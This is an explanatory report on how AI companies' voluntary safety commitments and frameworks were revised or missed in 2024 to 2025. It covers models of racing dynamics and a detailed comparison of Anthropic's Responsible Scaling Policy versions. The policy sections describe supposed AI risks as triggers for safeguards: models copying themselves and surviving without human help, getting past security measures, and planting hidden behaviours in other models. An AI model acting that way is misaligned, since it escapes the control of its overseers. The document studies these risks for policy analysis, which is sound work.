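# Weakened, revised and missed voluntary AI safety commitments, 2024 to 2025

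## What had the companies promised, and who could hold them to it?

Between 2023 and early 2025, the companies that build the most capable AI models publicly promised to test new models for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, to publish what they found, and to hold a model back until they had made it safe enough. No law required them to make these promises. In 2024 and 2025, several companies rewrote or narrowed some of the promises and kept others late or not at all. Companies and critics still disagree about how much of this broke the promises and how much was routine revision.

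The promises come from three sources. In July 2023, leading companies made a set of pledges to the US government, known as the White House commitments. In May 2024, a larger group signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, at a summit in Seoul. The third source is the safety framework that each Seoul signatory agreed to publish, a policy on how the company tests its models for severe risks and what it does if they are dangerous. All three cover frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of their time. Whether a company broke its word depends heavily on a few phrases in these documents.

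### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from seven companies. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight items. The companies promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, so that anyone who copies them has the model.

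Later disputes over missing reports concern item six, in which the companies commit to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should cover the safety evaluations the company ran (including those for dangerous capabilities, as far as it can responsibly disclose them), the model's important limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Companies call these reports model cards or system cards; here, "safety report" means either.

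The wording of that sentence narrows the duty. The duty covers only public releases, so a company need not report on a model it uses only internally. Nobody defined "significant". "Within scope" refers to a clause at the top of the document that limits commitments on particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier.

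The word "current" is ambiguous. If it means July 2023, practically every flagship model released since then is in scope, because it soon became easy to beat GPT-4 as it stood that summer. If the frontier moves with time, a company must report only on a model that beats everything on the market on the day of release, and not on a strong model that ranks second. The list of named models fits the first reading somewhat better because it ties the comparison to a date, but the wording leaves both readings open.

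The 2023 pledge also set no deadline for the reports it required, so a company that published three weeks after launch could plausibly claim to have kept its promise. In *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, OpenAI promised to publish a system card for deep research, its new research tool, before it expanded access, by which time the first users would already have the product. California's Senate Bill 53, by contrast, requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model, according to the extracts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

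The pledges had no fixed end date. The companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and no clause ends them when the administration that collected them leaves office. The document provides for no body to check compliance and no penalty for failing to comply. The White House described the pledges as only a first step towards "developing and enforcing binding obligations". VentureBeat reported in *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* that the commitments "are not enforceable". It quoted Paul Barrett of New York University, who welcomed the promise to test before release and said that Congress now had to legislate on transparency.

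### The Seoul commitments

Ten months later the British and South Korean governments secured a more ambitious text at the AI Seoul Summit, held on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the opening day, the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) listed sixteen signatories, including all seven of the White House companies, xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, just before the follow-up summit in Paris.

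Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit, and several did not. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out what the companies would do in eight numbered paragraphs, and AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text. Each company agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, as appropriate, before and during training (paragraph I). It would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and monitor how close its models came to them (II). It would also explain how it would keep risks within those thresholds (III) and what it would do if a model reached one (IV).

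The strongest pledge in either set is at the end of paragraph IV, where the companies commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Prize winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, specifically praised this promise in the UK government's announcement, and added that regulation would obviously have to accompany it.

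The promise is strong, but the company decides when it applies. It defines the threshold, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government where appropriate, then tests the model and judges whether its own protections are good enough. The commitments also state that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but do not specify who should make that assessment.

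The companies promised to be transparent with the public about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society (VII). They would share the more sensitive detail with trusted actors, including home governments, as appropriate. They also promised to explain "how, if at all," governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their frameworks and their adherence to them (VIII). The words "if at all" mean that a company can comply by disclosing that it involves no outsiders.

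The Seoul commitments also extended the reporting duty. In the preamble, the signatories affirm a list of current best practices that closely follows the White House items and includes public reporting of a model's capabilities and limitations. xAI, which was not among the seven companies of July 2023, thus took on this promise in May 2024. The wording is vaguer than in the White House text and does not mention "all" significant releases, but the scope is wider. The Seoul text covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, while the White House text requires a model to be more powerful than them. A model that only equals the most advanced ones is therefore covered by the Seoul text but arguably not by the earlier pledge.

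What can count as a breach depends largely on one passage in the preamble. Under it, the companies' approaches to the eight paragraphs "may evolve in the future" given the state of the science, and when they do, the companies will "provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said on the day the commitments were made that the company was "particularly glad to endorse" the emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science.

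On a plain reading, the Seoul commitments allow a company to rewrite its framework, even to make it laxer, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons. A company breaks the commitments if it changes course quietly or announces a change without giving reasons. It arguably also breaks them if it acts against the framework it still has in force, since paragraph VI commits signatories to adhere to the first five paragraphs.

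This freedom has a limit, though a blurry one. Companies may change their approach to meeting the three stated outcomes, but not the outcomes themselves, the first of which is that they effectively identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. A company that gave up thresholds entirely, or dropped the promise not to deploy in extreme cases, could point out that paragraphs II and IV are among the things that may evolve. A critic could answer that little remains of the outcome without those paragraphs. Both readings are defensible, and the signatories appointed nobody to decide between them.

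### How a safety framework works

Safety frameworks are older than the Seoul summit. METR introduced the idea in 2023, Anthropic published the first framework that September, and OpenAI followed that December. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve frameworks.

Most of them are built around an if-then rule. If tests show that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous ability (a capability threshold), the company must have certain safeguards in place before going further. These may protect against misuse of the model, theft of its weights or harmful action by the model itself.

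Biological weapons are the standard example. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model has High capability if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables a novice with only a basic relevant technical background to create a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means beyond what the same person could have done with the tools available in 2021. If a model is that capable, OpenAI must tighten its security. Before releasing the model outside the company, OpenAI must also have stronger protection against misuse, such as refusals that are hard to circumvent, monitoring that catches people who get round them, or access for trusted users only.

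A model reaches Critical, the more dangerous level, if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering process with laboratory tools and no human help. OpenAI is then to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

To apply the rule, OpenAI first runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. It reports the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper work, such as testing by human experts. If the model has crossed it, a further report describes the safeguards and the evidence that they work, and the group recommends for or against release. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. A board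 committee oversees these decisions and, as OpenAI told governments before the Paris summit, has the authority to delay a release.

Anthropic's version of the same rule, in the policy that METR surveyed, applies to any model that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a model requires AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards that Anthropic first applied in May 2025.

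Applying the rule mostly takes judgment, because someone has to decide when the words "meaningful", "significantly" and "sufficiently" apply. OpenAI says that test scores inform its finding that a model has crossed a threshold, but that the finding also "reflects holistic judgment". xAI and Magic rely much more on numerical benchmarks, according to METR. Outsiders can check a benchmark score more easily than a judgment, although the benchmark may measure the wrong thing. Not all the frameworks contain the full rule. Of the twelve that METR compared, nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. All twelve had a passage on updating the policy.

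Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) analysed which actions OpenAI's framework demands, encourages, allows or discourages, and put their conclusion in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. That claim is hard to fault. OpenAI writes flatly that it will not deploy highly capable models until it has sufficiently minimised the risk, but it also decides what is sufficient. A framework still gives outsiders a public standard for judging the company's conduct, as long as the standard stays the same.

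### Who may change a framework, and who judges compliance

It stays the same for as long as the company chooses. The table draws on the extracts METR collected in December 2025 and, for Anthropic, on the July 2026 text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Company | Who changes the framework | Checks on compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose; the board approves, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Staff reports of noncompliance; a third-party review of procedure about once a year |
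| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group recommends; leadership decides | Staff reports of noncompliance; outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it, "when available and feasible" |
| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the new version | Its own assessment of adherence, at least once a year |
| Microsoft | The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes before adoption | Internal audit and board oversight |
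| G42 | An internal governance board proposes; the executive committee approves | Reviews by the same governance board; a yearly external review of whether the framework is adequate |

The middle column lists no government and no outside organisation with a veto. The closest is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from management, but the board only consults it on changes to the policy. Anthropic commits to publishing each new version by the day it takes effect, with a log of the changes. Microsoft promises to publish updates "where appropriate", a weaker commitment than the one it made in Seoul.

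A company can also change its rule just as the rule starts to apply. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. In August 2026 it determined that an upcoming system, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. The rewrite is not necessarily evasion, since the 2025 text required OpenAI to halt until it had specified adequate safeguards, and specifying them means writing something new. But OpenAI was still redrafting a rule that it had to obey.

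Companies also largely judge their own compliance. When Anthropic replaced the first version of its policy in October 2024, it reviewed its own record and published the result on its policy page. It had finished its latest round of evaluations three days past the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one domain had not been designed to show the safety margin that the policy mentioned. Anthropic concluded that these lapses posed minimal risk. The new policy lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed testing.

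Each of those judgements may well be right, and three days is not much. Outsiders would probably never have learned of the lapses if Anthropic had kept quiet. But the same company wrote the rule, found the breach, judged how serious it was and then relaxed the rule. The yearly outside review Anthropic has since promised would only partly change this, because Anthropic says it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

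The governments that collected the pledges did not provide the missing oversight. Like the White House document, the Seoul text has no monitor and no penalty, and its paragraph on accountability commits companies to developing and reviewing their own internal arrangements. The public update log for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has two entries, one for the original publication and one for the signatories added in February 2025. The non-profit METR kept a public list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showing which signatories had published a framework and which had not.

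Legislators have since begun to turn parts of the promises into legal duties. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework, though the developer still decides much of its content. OpenAI responded in May 2026 with a separate document on its legal obligations in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its practices, including those that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and likewise uses other documents to address legal requirements that exceed or differ from it.

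## How can competitive pressure be told from ordinary revision?

When a company rewrites its own safety rule, the new text can look the same whether the company acted under competitive pressure or made an ordinary revision. Competitive pressure is the incentive to spend less time or money on safety because a rival may otherwise get ahead. In an ordinary revision, the company changes a rule because experience or new evidence has shown that it was wrong, unclear or impractical.

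### Why companies cut safety work they would all prefer to keep

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe safety in a race as a collective action problem in which every company would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to gain by being less careful itself. Suppose companies A and B must each decide whether to keep or cut a month of safety tests before a launch. The numbers below are invented and show what each outcome is worth to each company, with A's value first.

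| | B keeps the tests | B cuts the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the tests** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A cuts the tests** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B keeps its tests, A gets 8 by cutting its own and 6 by keeping them. If B cuts, A gets 3 by cutting and 1 by keeping. A therefore does better by cutting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both cut and get 3 each, when they could have had 6 each by keeping their tests. This can happen even if neither company is reckless or doubts the danger.

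A promise alone doesn't help, because even if A is certain that B will keep its word, A still gets 8 by cutting the tests and only 6 by keeping them. A large enough penalty would lead both companies to keep the tests. If cutting them costs a company 3, through a fine or lost customers, it yields 5 against a rival that keeps its tests and 0 against one that cuts them, while keeping them still yields 6 and 1. With these numbers, any penalty above 2 is enough.

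An agreement can work too, but it depends on trust. Suppose the penalty of 3 applies only to a company that breaks a pact its rival has kept. A now prefers to keep its tests if B does (6 against 5) and to cut them if B cuts (3 against 1). If p is the probability that B keeps its tests, A should keep its own when 6p + 1(1 − p) is greater than 5p + 3(1 − p), which means when p is above two thirds. Inspections or published test results can raise p and make the pact credible. But a rumour that B is cutting its tests could lead A to cut its own, even if A's view of the danger hasn't changed.

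Repeated rounds can discourage A from cutting its tests even without a formal penalty. If B responds to a cut by cutting its own tests in every later round, A gains 2 once and loses 3 in each round after that. A then does at least as well by keeping its tests, as long as the chance of another round is at least 40% and B can see what A did.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, simulated safety pledges backed by sanctions. If a developer broke its pledge, its partner or an outside institution slowed it down. In a short race, this produced good outcomes at every level of risk they considered. The White House and Seoul commitments have no such sanction, so the result gives little reason to expect them to hold.

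### How far the cutting goes, and when it doesn't happen

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) allows for more than two competitors and for degrees of safety. In its model, each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins the race. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

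Suppose n teams are racing, and none knows any team's capability, including its own. Each chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and its enmity e measures how much it minds a rival winning. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, where a larger μ means that skimping on safety helps less. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team. In the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, the cut adds a disaster risk of ε. These effects balance when s = μ/(en). With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If two teams have half that enmity, they choose full safety, as teams do whenever μ is at least en. Whether a race leads to safety cuts therefore depends on how much a team gains by skimping and how much it minds losing.

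The two-team risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows the other's capability, because a leader with a close rival then knows that it must take risks. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found instead that hidden capabilities make restraint harder. Its two firms can change speed at any time, so secrecy lets one build a lead before the other can respond. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their level of safety only once. AI companies release models repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's setup fits them better on this point.

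Fudenberg and Koh also show that shared danger can be enough to restrain firms that care only about profit. In their model, a disaster ends both firms' profits and becomes more likely as the leading firm gets further ahead of what safety research can handle. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the type they mainly study, in which firms respond only to the current state of the race. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but there is one in which the leader pauses to let safety research catch up, called pacing. At intermediate levels of risk, both are possible, so knowing the firms' incentives is not enough to predict what they will do.

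The argument for a race to the bottom can also fail for more ordinary reasons. Being first has to be an advantage, and Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers often do better because they can learn from the leader's research and face less uncertainty about regulation. Rivals have to be close, since a company with a long lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. The company also has to avoid much of the cost of its failures. Drug companies gain from reaching the market early, but regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive for them. Finally, Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as if they wanted only profit, an assumption they call a worst case and do not find plausible.

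There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Contrary to the preregistered hypotheses, players were no more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

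In exploratory analyses, players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so. The evidence for an effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just played safe, the effect was statistically significant with first-round choices included (p = 0.048) but not without them (p = 0.113). Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one.

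### What else could weaken a promise

The simplest alternative to competitive pressure is that the company learned something. Companies wrote their first safety frameworks with almost no experience of applying one, and Han and colleagues cite the old problem in technology policy that nobody can predict a technology's effects until it is in use, when it is harder to control. Some early rules were bound to be mistaken, and correcting them sometimes means loosening them. Anthropic's move from three-month to six-month testing intervals counts as ordinary revision if the shorter interval rushed the tests and made them worse.

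Companies can neglect safety even without competitors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. This would be true of a monopolist too. In its model of racing, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly separates the effect of competition from the effects of impatience and of risk that falls on others. Askell and colleagues note that companies may also fail to foresee the consequences of investing very little in safety, and so let other companies down unintentionally.

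Askell and colleagues compare two examples of industry self-regulation. The American nuclear industry's inspection body is generally considered more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because a government regulator monitors the nuclear body and can impose meaningful sanctions. If that is the reason, AI companies could neglect unenforced promises even when competitive pressure is low.

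A changed political climate could have the same effect. Industries sometimes regulate themselves to avoid government regulation, and a promise made for that purpose loses much of its value to the company once regulation looks unlikely. The administration that collected the White House commitments wanted binding rules to come after them, and it left office in January 2025. If politics was the main cause, several companies should have changed their commitments at about the same time, including those with no launch coming up.

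These explanations can overlap. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, a guide to finding the causes of single events, Collier (2011) treated rival explanations as mutually exclusive, but he accepted in a 2019 addendum that they need not be. In the payoff table, for example, if a political change reduces the penalty for cutting from 3 to 1, both companies go back to cutting, because competition still rewards it and the penalty no longer deters them. In a case like this, it makes more sense to ask whether the company would have made the change without a rival than to look for a single cause.

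### What the observable marks are worth

Outsiders rarely see the deliberations behind a change, so they have to infer the reason from what they can observe. The table lists roughly what they would expect to see under each explanation.

| Mark | Competitive pressure | Learning from practice | Neglect | Political climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Looser | Looser or stricter | Text unchanged, practice slips | Looser where officials have lost interest |
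| Timing | Near a launch, the company's own or a rival's | When the rule first binds | As deadlines pass | After an election or policy change |
| Openness | Quiet if critics would object | Open | No announcement | Open, perhaps with publicity |
| Reason given | Often "we learned" | A specific defect | None, or a late excuse | The government's new priorities |
| Offsetting additions | Few or cheap | New measures with the same aim | None | Measures the government favours |
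| Rival named | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | Sometimes a rival country |

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, explain how to weigh such evidence. For each explanation, estimate how likely the evidence would be if that explanation were true. The ratio of two such estimates shows how far to shift the odds between them:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

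Suppose a company loosens a testing rule in the month before a launch. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that 60% of the loosenings caused by competitive pressure happen that close to a launch, as do 40% of those caused by learning. The likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, so someone who started at even odds between these two explanations should raise the probability of competitive pressure only to 60%. Fairfield and Charman suggest treating evidence as decisive at around 30 decibels on their scale, a ratio of 1,000 to 1, while a ratio of 1.5 is less than 2 decibels.

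Timing is weak evidence because a rule hardly constrains a company until a model nears its threshold, and before then nobody has much reason to look for the rule's defects or to break it. Once a model gets there, staff may discover that a required test is badly designed when it is already delaying a product. OpenAI's redraft of its rules in August 2026, as Astra approached the Critical threshold, would be expected under either explanation. Timing is more informative if the company had described the defect months earlier, before it knew that the rule would delay anything. A change made days after a rival's launch, when the company was not close to a launch of its own, would be better evidence of competitive pressure.

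The direction of a company's revisions helps distinguish competitive pressure from ordinary revision only when all of them are counted, including the ones that made its rules stricter. A collection of weakened promises includes only changes in one direction, so their shared direction shows nothing about the cause.

How openly a company changed a rule is better evidence of whether it broke the Seoul commitments than of why it made the change. A company may stay quiet because it is under pressure and wants to avoid criticism, or out of negligence, because nobody thought about publishing the change.

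A company's stated reason needs similar caution. Fairfield and Charman advise treating testimony as the fact that a source said something, then asking how likely the source was to say it under each explanation. Nearly every company will say it has learned from experience, whether or not it has, so the statement is weak evidence. A specific claim that outsiders can check, such as that a test could not distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, deserves more weight.

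Naming a rival is probably stronger evidence because it is awkward for a company to admit that a rival's conduct lowered its standards. If a company were five times as likely to name a rival under competitive pressure as after ordinary learning, even odds of competitive pressure would rise to an 83% probability. The company could still be making an excuse or trying to influence legislators. A competitor clause, which lets a company lower its safeguards or decline to pause because of what a rival does, concerns future conduct and doesn't establish why the company changed its rules when it adopted the clause.

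Offsetting additions help show that a change was ordinary revision only if they do the same job as the measure they replace. A company that drops an expensive test and adds a page of principles has saved time and money. If it replaces the test with one that takes as long and finds more, competitive pressure is a poor explanation. Collier would call checking for such an advantage a hoop test, which an explanation must pass to remain plausible but which doesn't prove it. If a change saved no time or money and gave the company no other advantage over its rivals, competitive pressure fails the test as an explanation. What Collier calls a smoking gun might be an internal instruction to skip a test because a rival was about to launch.

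Several weak signs of competitive pressure can together make a strong case, but it is easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the launch was close (a likelihood ratio of 1.5), the company added nothing in return (2) and it gave no specific reason (2). Multiplied together, these turn even odds into 6 to 1, or 86%. But a company hurrying towards a launch may explain the change poorly and postpone replacement measures even when the old rule was defective. If the last two signs are therefore worth only 1.3 each once the timing is known, the probability is about 72%. This figure compares competitive pressure only with learning. If a company fails to publish a safety report, the same signs may fit neglect just as well.

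## What did Anthropic change in its Responsible Scaling Policy?

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and revised it three times before launching Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time, on 22 May 2025. Each revision came with a change log, so outsiders can compare the rules and check Anthropic's reasons. Checking the changes separately is useful because Anthropic often loosened one rule and tightened another in the same revision.

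| | 1.0 (September 2023) | 2.0 (October 2024) | 2.1 (March 2025) | 2.2 (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit between full tests | Three months | Six months | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Safety margin in the tests | Sixfold, as a target | No figure | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Early signs of autonomous replication | Trigger ASL-3 | Trigger more testing | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The next level, ASL-4 | Define its capabilities and tests before training an ASL-3 model | Add its thresholds, and assess an ASL-3 model against them before deployment | Add further thresholds while upgrading safeguards | Unchanged |
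| Insiders outside ASL-3 security | No stated exclusion | Highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state | Unchanged | Anyone compromised by a state, and anyone who has or can request access to systems that process model weights |

### Testing less often, with no fixed margin

Under version 1.0, Anthropic had to test a model for ASL-3 capabilities every time its effective compute grew fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic aimed to set the test thresholds low enough that a model reaching them would need another sixfold increase in effective compute before it became dangerous. The effective compute of a model just below the thresholds could then grow almost fourfold before the next test without the model becoming dangerous.

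In version 2.0, Anthropic kept the fourfold rule but extended the testing interval from three months to six, saying the shorter cycle had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. It also dropped the sixfold margin, saying the science of evaluation was too immature to show how large the margin should be. Instead, staff informally forecast how much a model will improve before the next round of tests.

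Anthropic's own figures allow a rough check on the effect of these two changes. In a footnote to version 2.0, Anthropic informally estimated that improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting, are worth a threefold increase in effective compute per year. That is a factor of 3^(1/4), or 1.32, in three months and 3^(1/2), or 1.73, in six. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the trigger and then grows fourfold before the next test. With the three-month limit, it ends up 4 × 1.32 = 5.3 times past the trigger, still inside the old margin, but with the six-month limit it ends up 6.9 times past, outside that margin.

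The longer interval adds a fairly modest risk, but the old margin wouldn't have covered it, and the new policy has no fixed margin. But the sixfold figure may never have deserved much trust as a safeguard, because Anthropic had no reliable way to measure it.

Anthropic also stopped naming its tests in advance. For autonomy, version 1.0 contained five sample tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours, such as inserting a hidden behaviour into an open model. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. From version 2.0 on, staff choose the tests and write an argument that the model is far enough from the threshold. Anthropic explained that fixed tests can miss new dangers or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

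This looks like ordinary revision. In 2023, Anthropic called the five tasks placeholders and predicted that they would change substantially. That was more than a year before it dropped them, and before they had delayed any model. When it announced version 2.0, Anthropic said in general terms that it had learned from implementing the policy, which would be weak evidence on its own. The complaint about rushed testing is stronger evidence because it identifies a specific defect and a remedy that fits.

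### The four shortfalls

Anthropic's review of its first year under the old policy, published with version 2.0, listed four ways it had fallen short. The best known, and probably the least important, is that it finished its evaluations three days late. Anthropic said its teams used the extra days to draw better performance from the models they were testing, which improved the evaluations.

More seriously, some tests omitted basic techniques. Some did not use best-of-N, in which the model tries a task several times and the tester keeps the best attempt. If a model solves a task in 10% of attempts, it has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten. A single-attempt test can therefore greatly understate what a patient attacker could do with the model. Some tests also lacked chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model works through a problem in steps before answering. Anthropic thought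 it unlikely that the tests had greatly underestimated the model's abilities, and said that its internal report on the model disclosed the gaps.

Anthropic had also replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks with tests it believed were stronger. It did so without amending the policy, which could be read as requiring an amendment. The remaining shortfall concerned the sixfold margin in one domain, where Anthropic had relied on observation and rough prediction.

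Of these four shortfalls, only the weak testing methods would still count as one under version 2.0. The new policy allows six months between rounds of testing, which would cover the delay, and it no longer requires a fixed margin, so the missing buffer would not break a rule. Anthropic can also now change its tests without amending the policy. It concluded from its review that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of compliance.

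A critic could fairly call the first of those lessons convenient. The disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour, but it also helped the case for looser rules. The more lasting harm is that outsiders lost most of the precise rules they could have used to check the company. It is much harder to show that an argument about a model's distance from a threshold fell slightly short than to show that the company missed a deadline by three days.

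### Autonomous replication becomes a checkpoint

Under version 1.0, a model that passed half of the autonomy tasks needed ASL-3 safeguards because it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic would have had to pause training if the safeguards weren't ready. In version 2.0, similar abilities became a checkpoint for further testing, and Anthropic aims to "have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 security standard by the time a model reaches it.

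Anthropic said it had set the original threshold as a stopgap while it studied the threat, and that it no longer thought abilities at that level required ASL-3. Version 1.0 partly supports this, because Anthropic wrote there that such a model would probably be unable to survive in the real world or get past even simple security measures.

But Anthropic had wanted stronger security anyway, because a thief could misuse the model and because later improvements might conceivably let a stolen copy survive and spread. It didn't explain in 2024 why the second risk had become acceptable. This change is harder to classify than the longer testing interval, because it rests on a judgement about danger that Anthropic gave no evidence for. It could be a sound correction, but it also removed a rule that would have become expensive to follow as models got better at long tasks.

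### What version 2.0 added

Anthropic replaced the replication threshold with one for automated AI research. A model reaches it if it can fully replace an entry-level researcher who works remotely, or if it dramatically speeds up progress in AI. Anthropic defined a dramatic speedup as two average years of growth in effective compute within one year. It put average growth at 35-fold a year, so two years' growth would be roughly a thousandfold (35 × 35). A model at this threshold needs at least ASL-3 security, and Anthropic expected to require stronger security than that.

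Anthropic also introduced internal capability reports, which set out the evidence that a model is far enough from a threshold, and safeguards reports, which set out the evidence that the protections work. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, use these reports to decide whether to go ahead. Before going ahead, they must share the reports and their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promised to publish summaries when it deploys a model, to ask outside experts for input and to notify the US government if a model needs more than ASL-2 protection. It promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns, and it protected staff who report noncompliance from retaliation.

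Most of these additions concern procedure, and they don't replace a sixfold margin. The exception is a change in the burden of proof, which requires Anthropic to act as though a model has crossed a threshold unless it can show that the model is sufficiently far below it. This works much like a margin, because it requires caution when the evidence is uncertain. How well it works depends on how strictly Anthropic judges its own arguments, but the rule did have a real and costly effect in 2025.

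Some of the safeguards became looser. In version 1.0, Anthropic promised not to deploy an ASL-3 model until thorough red-teaming found "no risk of catastrophe", and it expected this to take world-class experts at least many dozens of hours per subject. In version 2.0, red-teaming has to show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic described the new requirements as less prescriptive and more focused on outcomes. The new version does stop specifying experts and hours, but it also lowers the required outcome. The old standard was probably impossible to meet, since testing can't prove that a public model has no weak spot.

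In version 2.0, Anthropic dropped without explanation its version 1.0 promise to manage its "plans and finances" so that it could afford a pause in training. It promised only to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses. The policy still includes the promise to pause. If a model requires ASL-3 security, Anthropic may not train models as capable as that one until the security is in place. The change log, which covers what Anthropic considered the most notable changes, has no entry for the dropped promise.

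Competitive pressure would explain this omission better than any other change in version 2.0, because keeping money in reserve for a pause is expensive for a company that has to keep up with its rivals. But the omission is weak evidence of that pressure, since someone may have just cut a sentence that had never affected the budget. The only passage about rivals is a clause in a new footnote, and it gives no reason for the other changes.

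### The promise to define ASL-4

In 2023, Anthropic defined only ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels for later. It promised to define "ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models" so that it wouldn't reach a new level without knowing what to look for next. The definition was to cover the dangerous capabilities and the tests that would give warning of them, but probably not ASL-4 safeguards, since Anthropic's summary of the levels didn't mention them.

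Anthropic gave up this promise in two steps. In version 2.0, it said it would add the ASL-4 thresholds and assess any model that needed ASL-3 against them before deployment. This moved the deadline from training to deployment and dropped the promise to define the tests in advance. In version 2.1, Anthropic promised only to add any thresholds for which its new safeguards would be insufficient, and to check the model against them, while it upgraded those safeguards.

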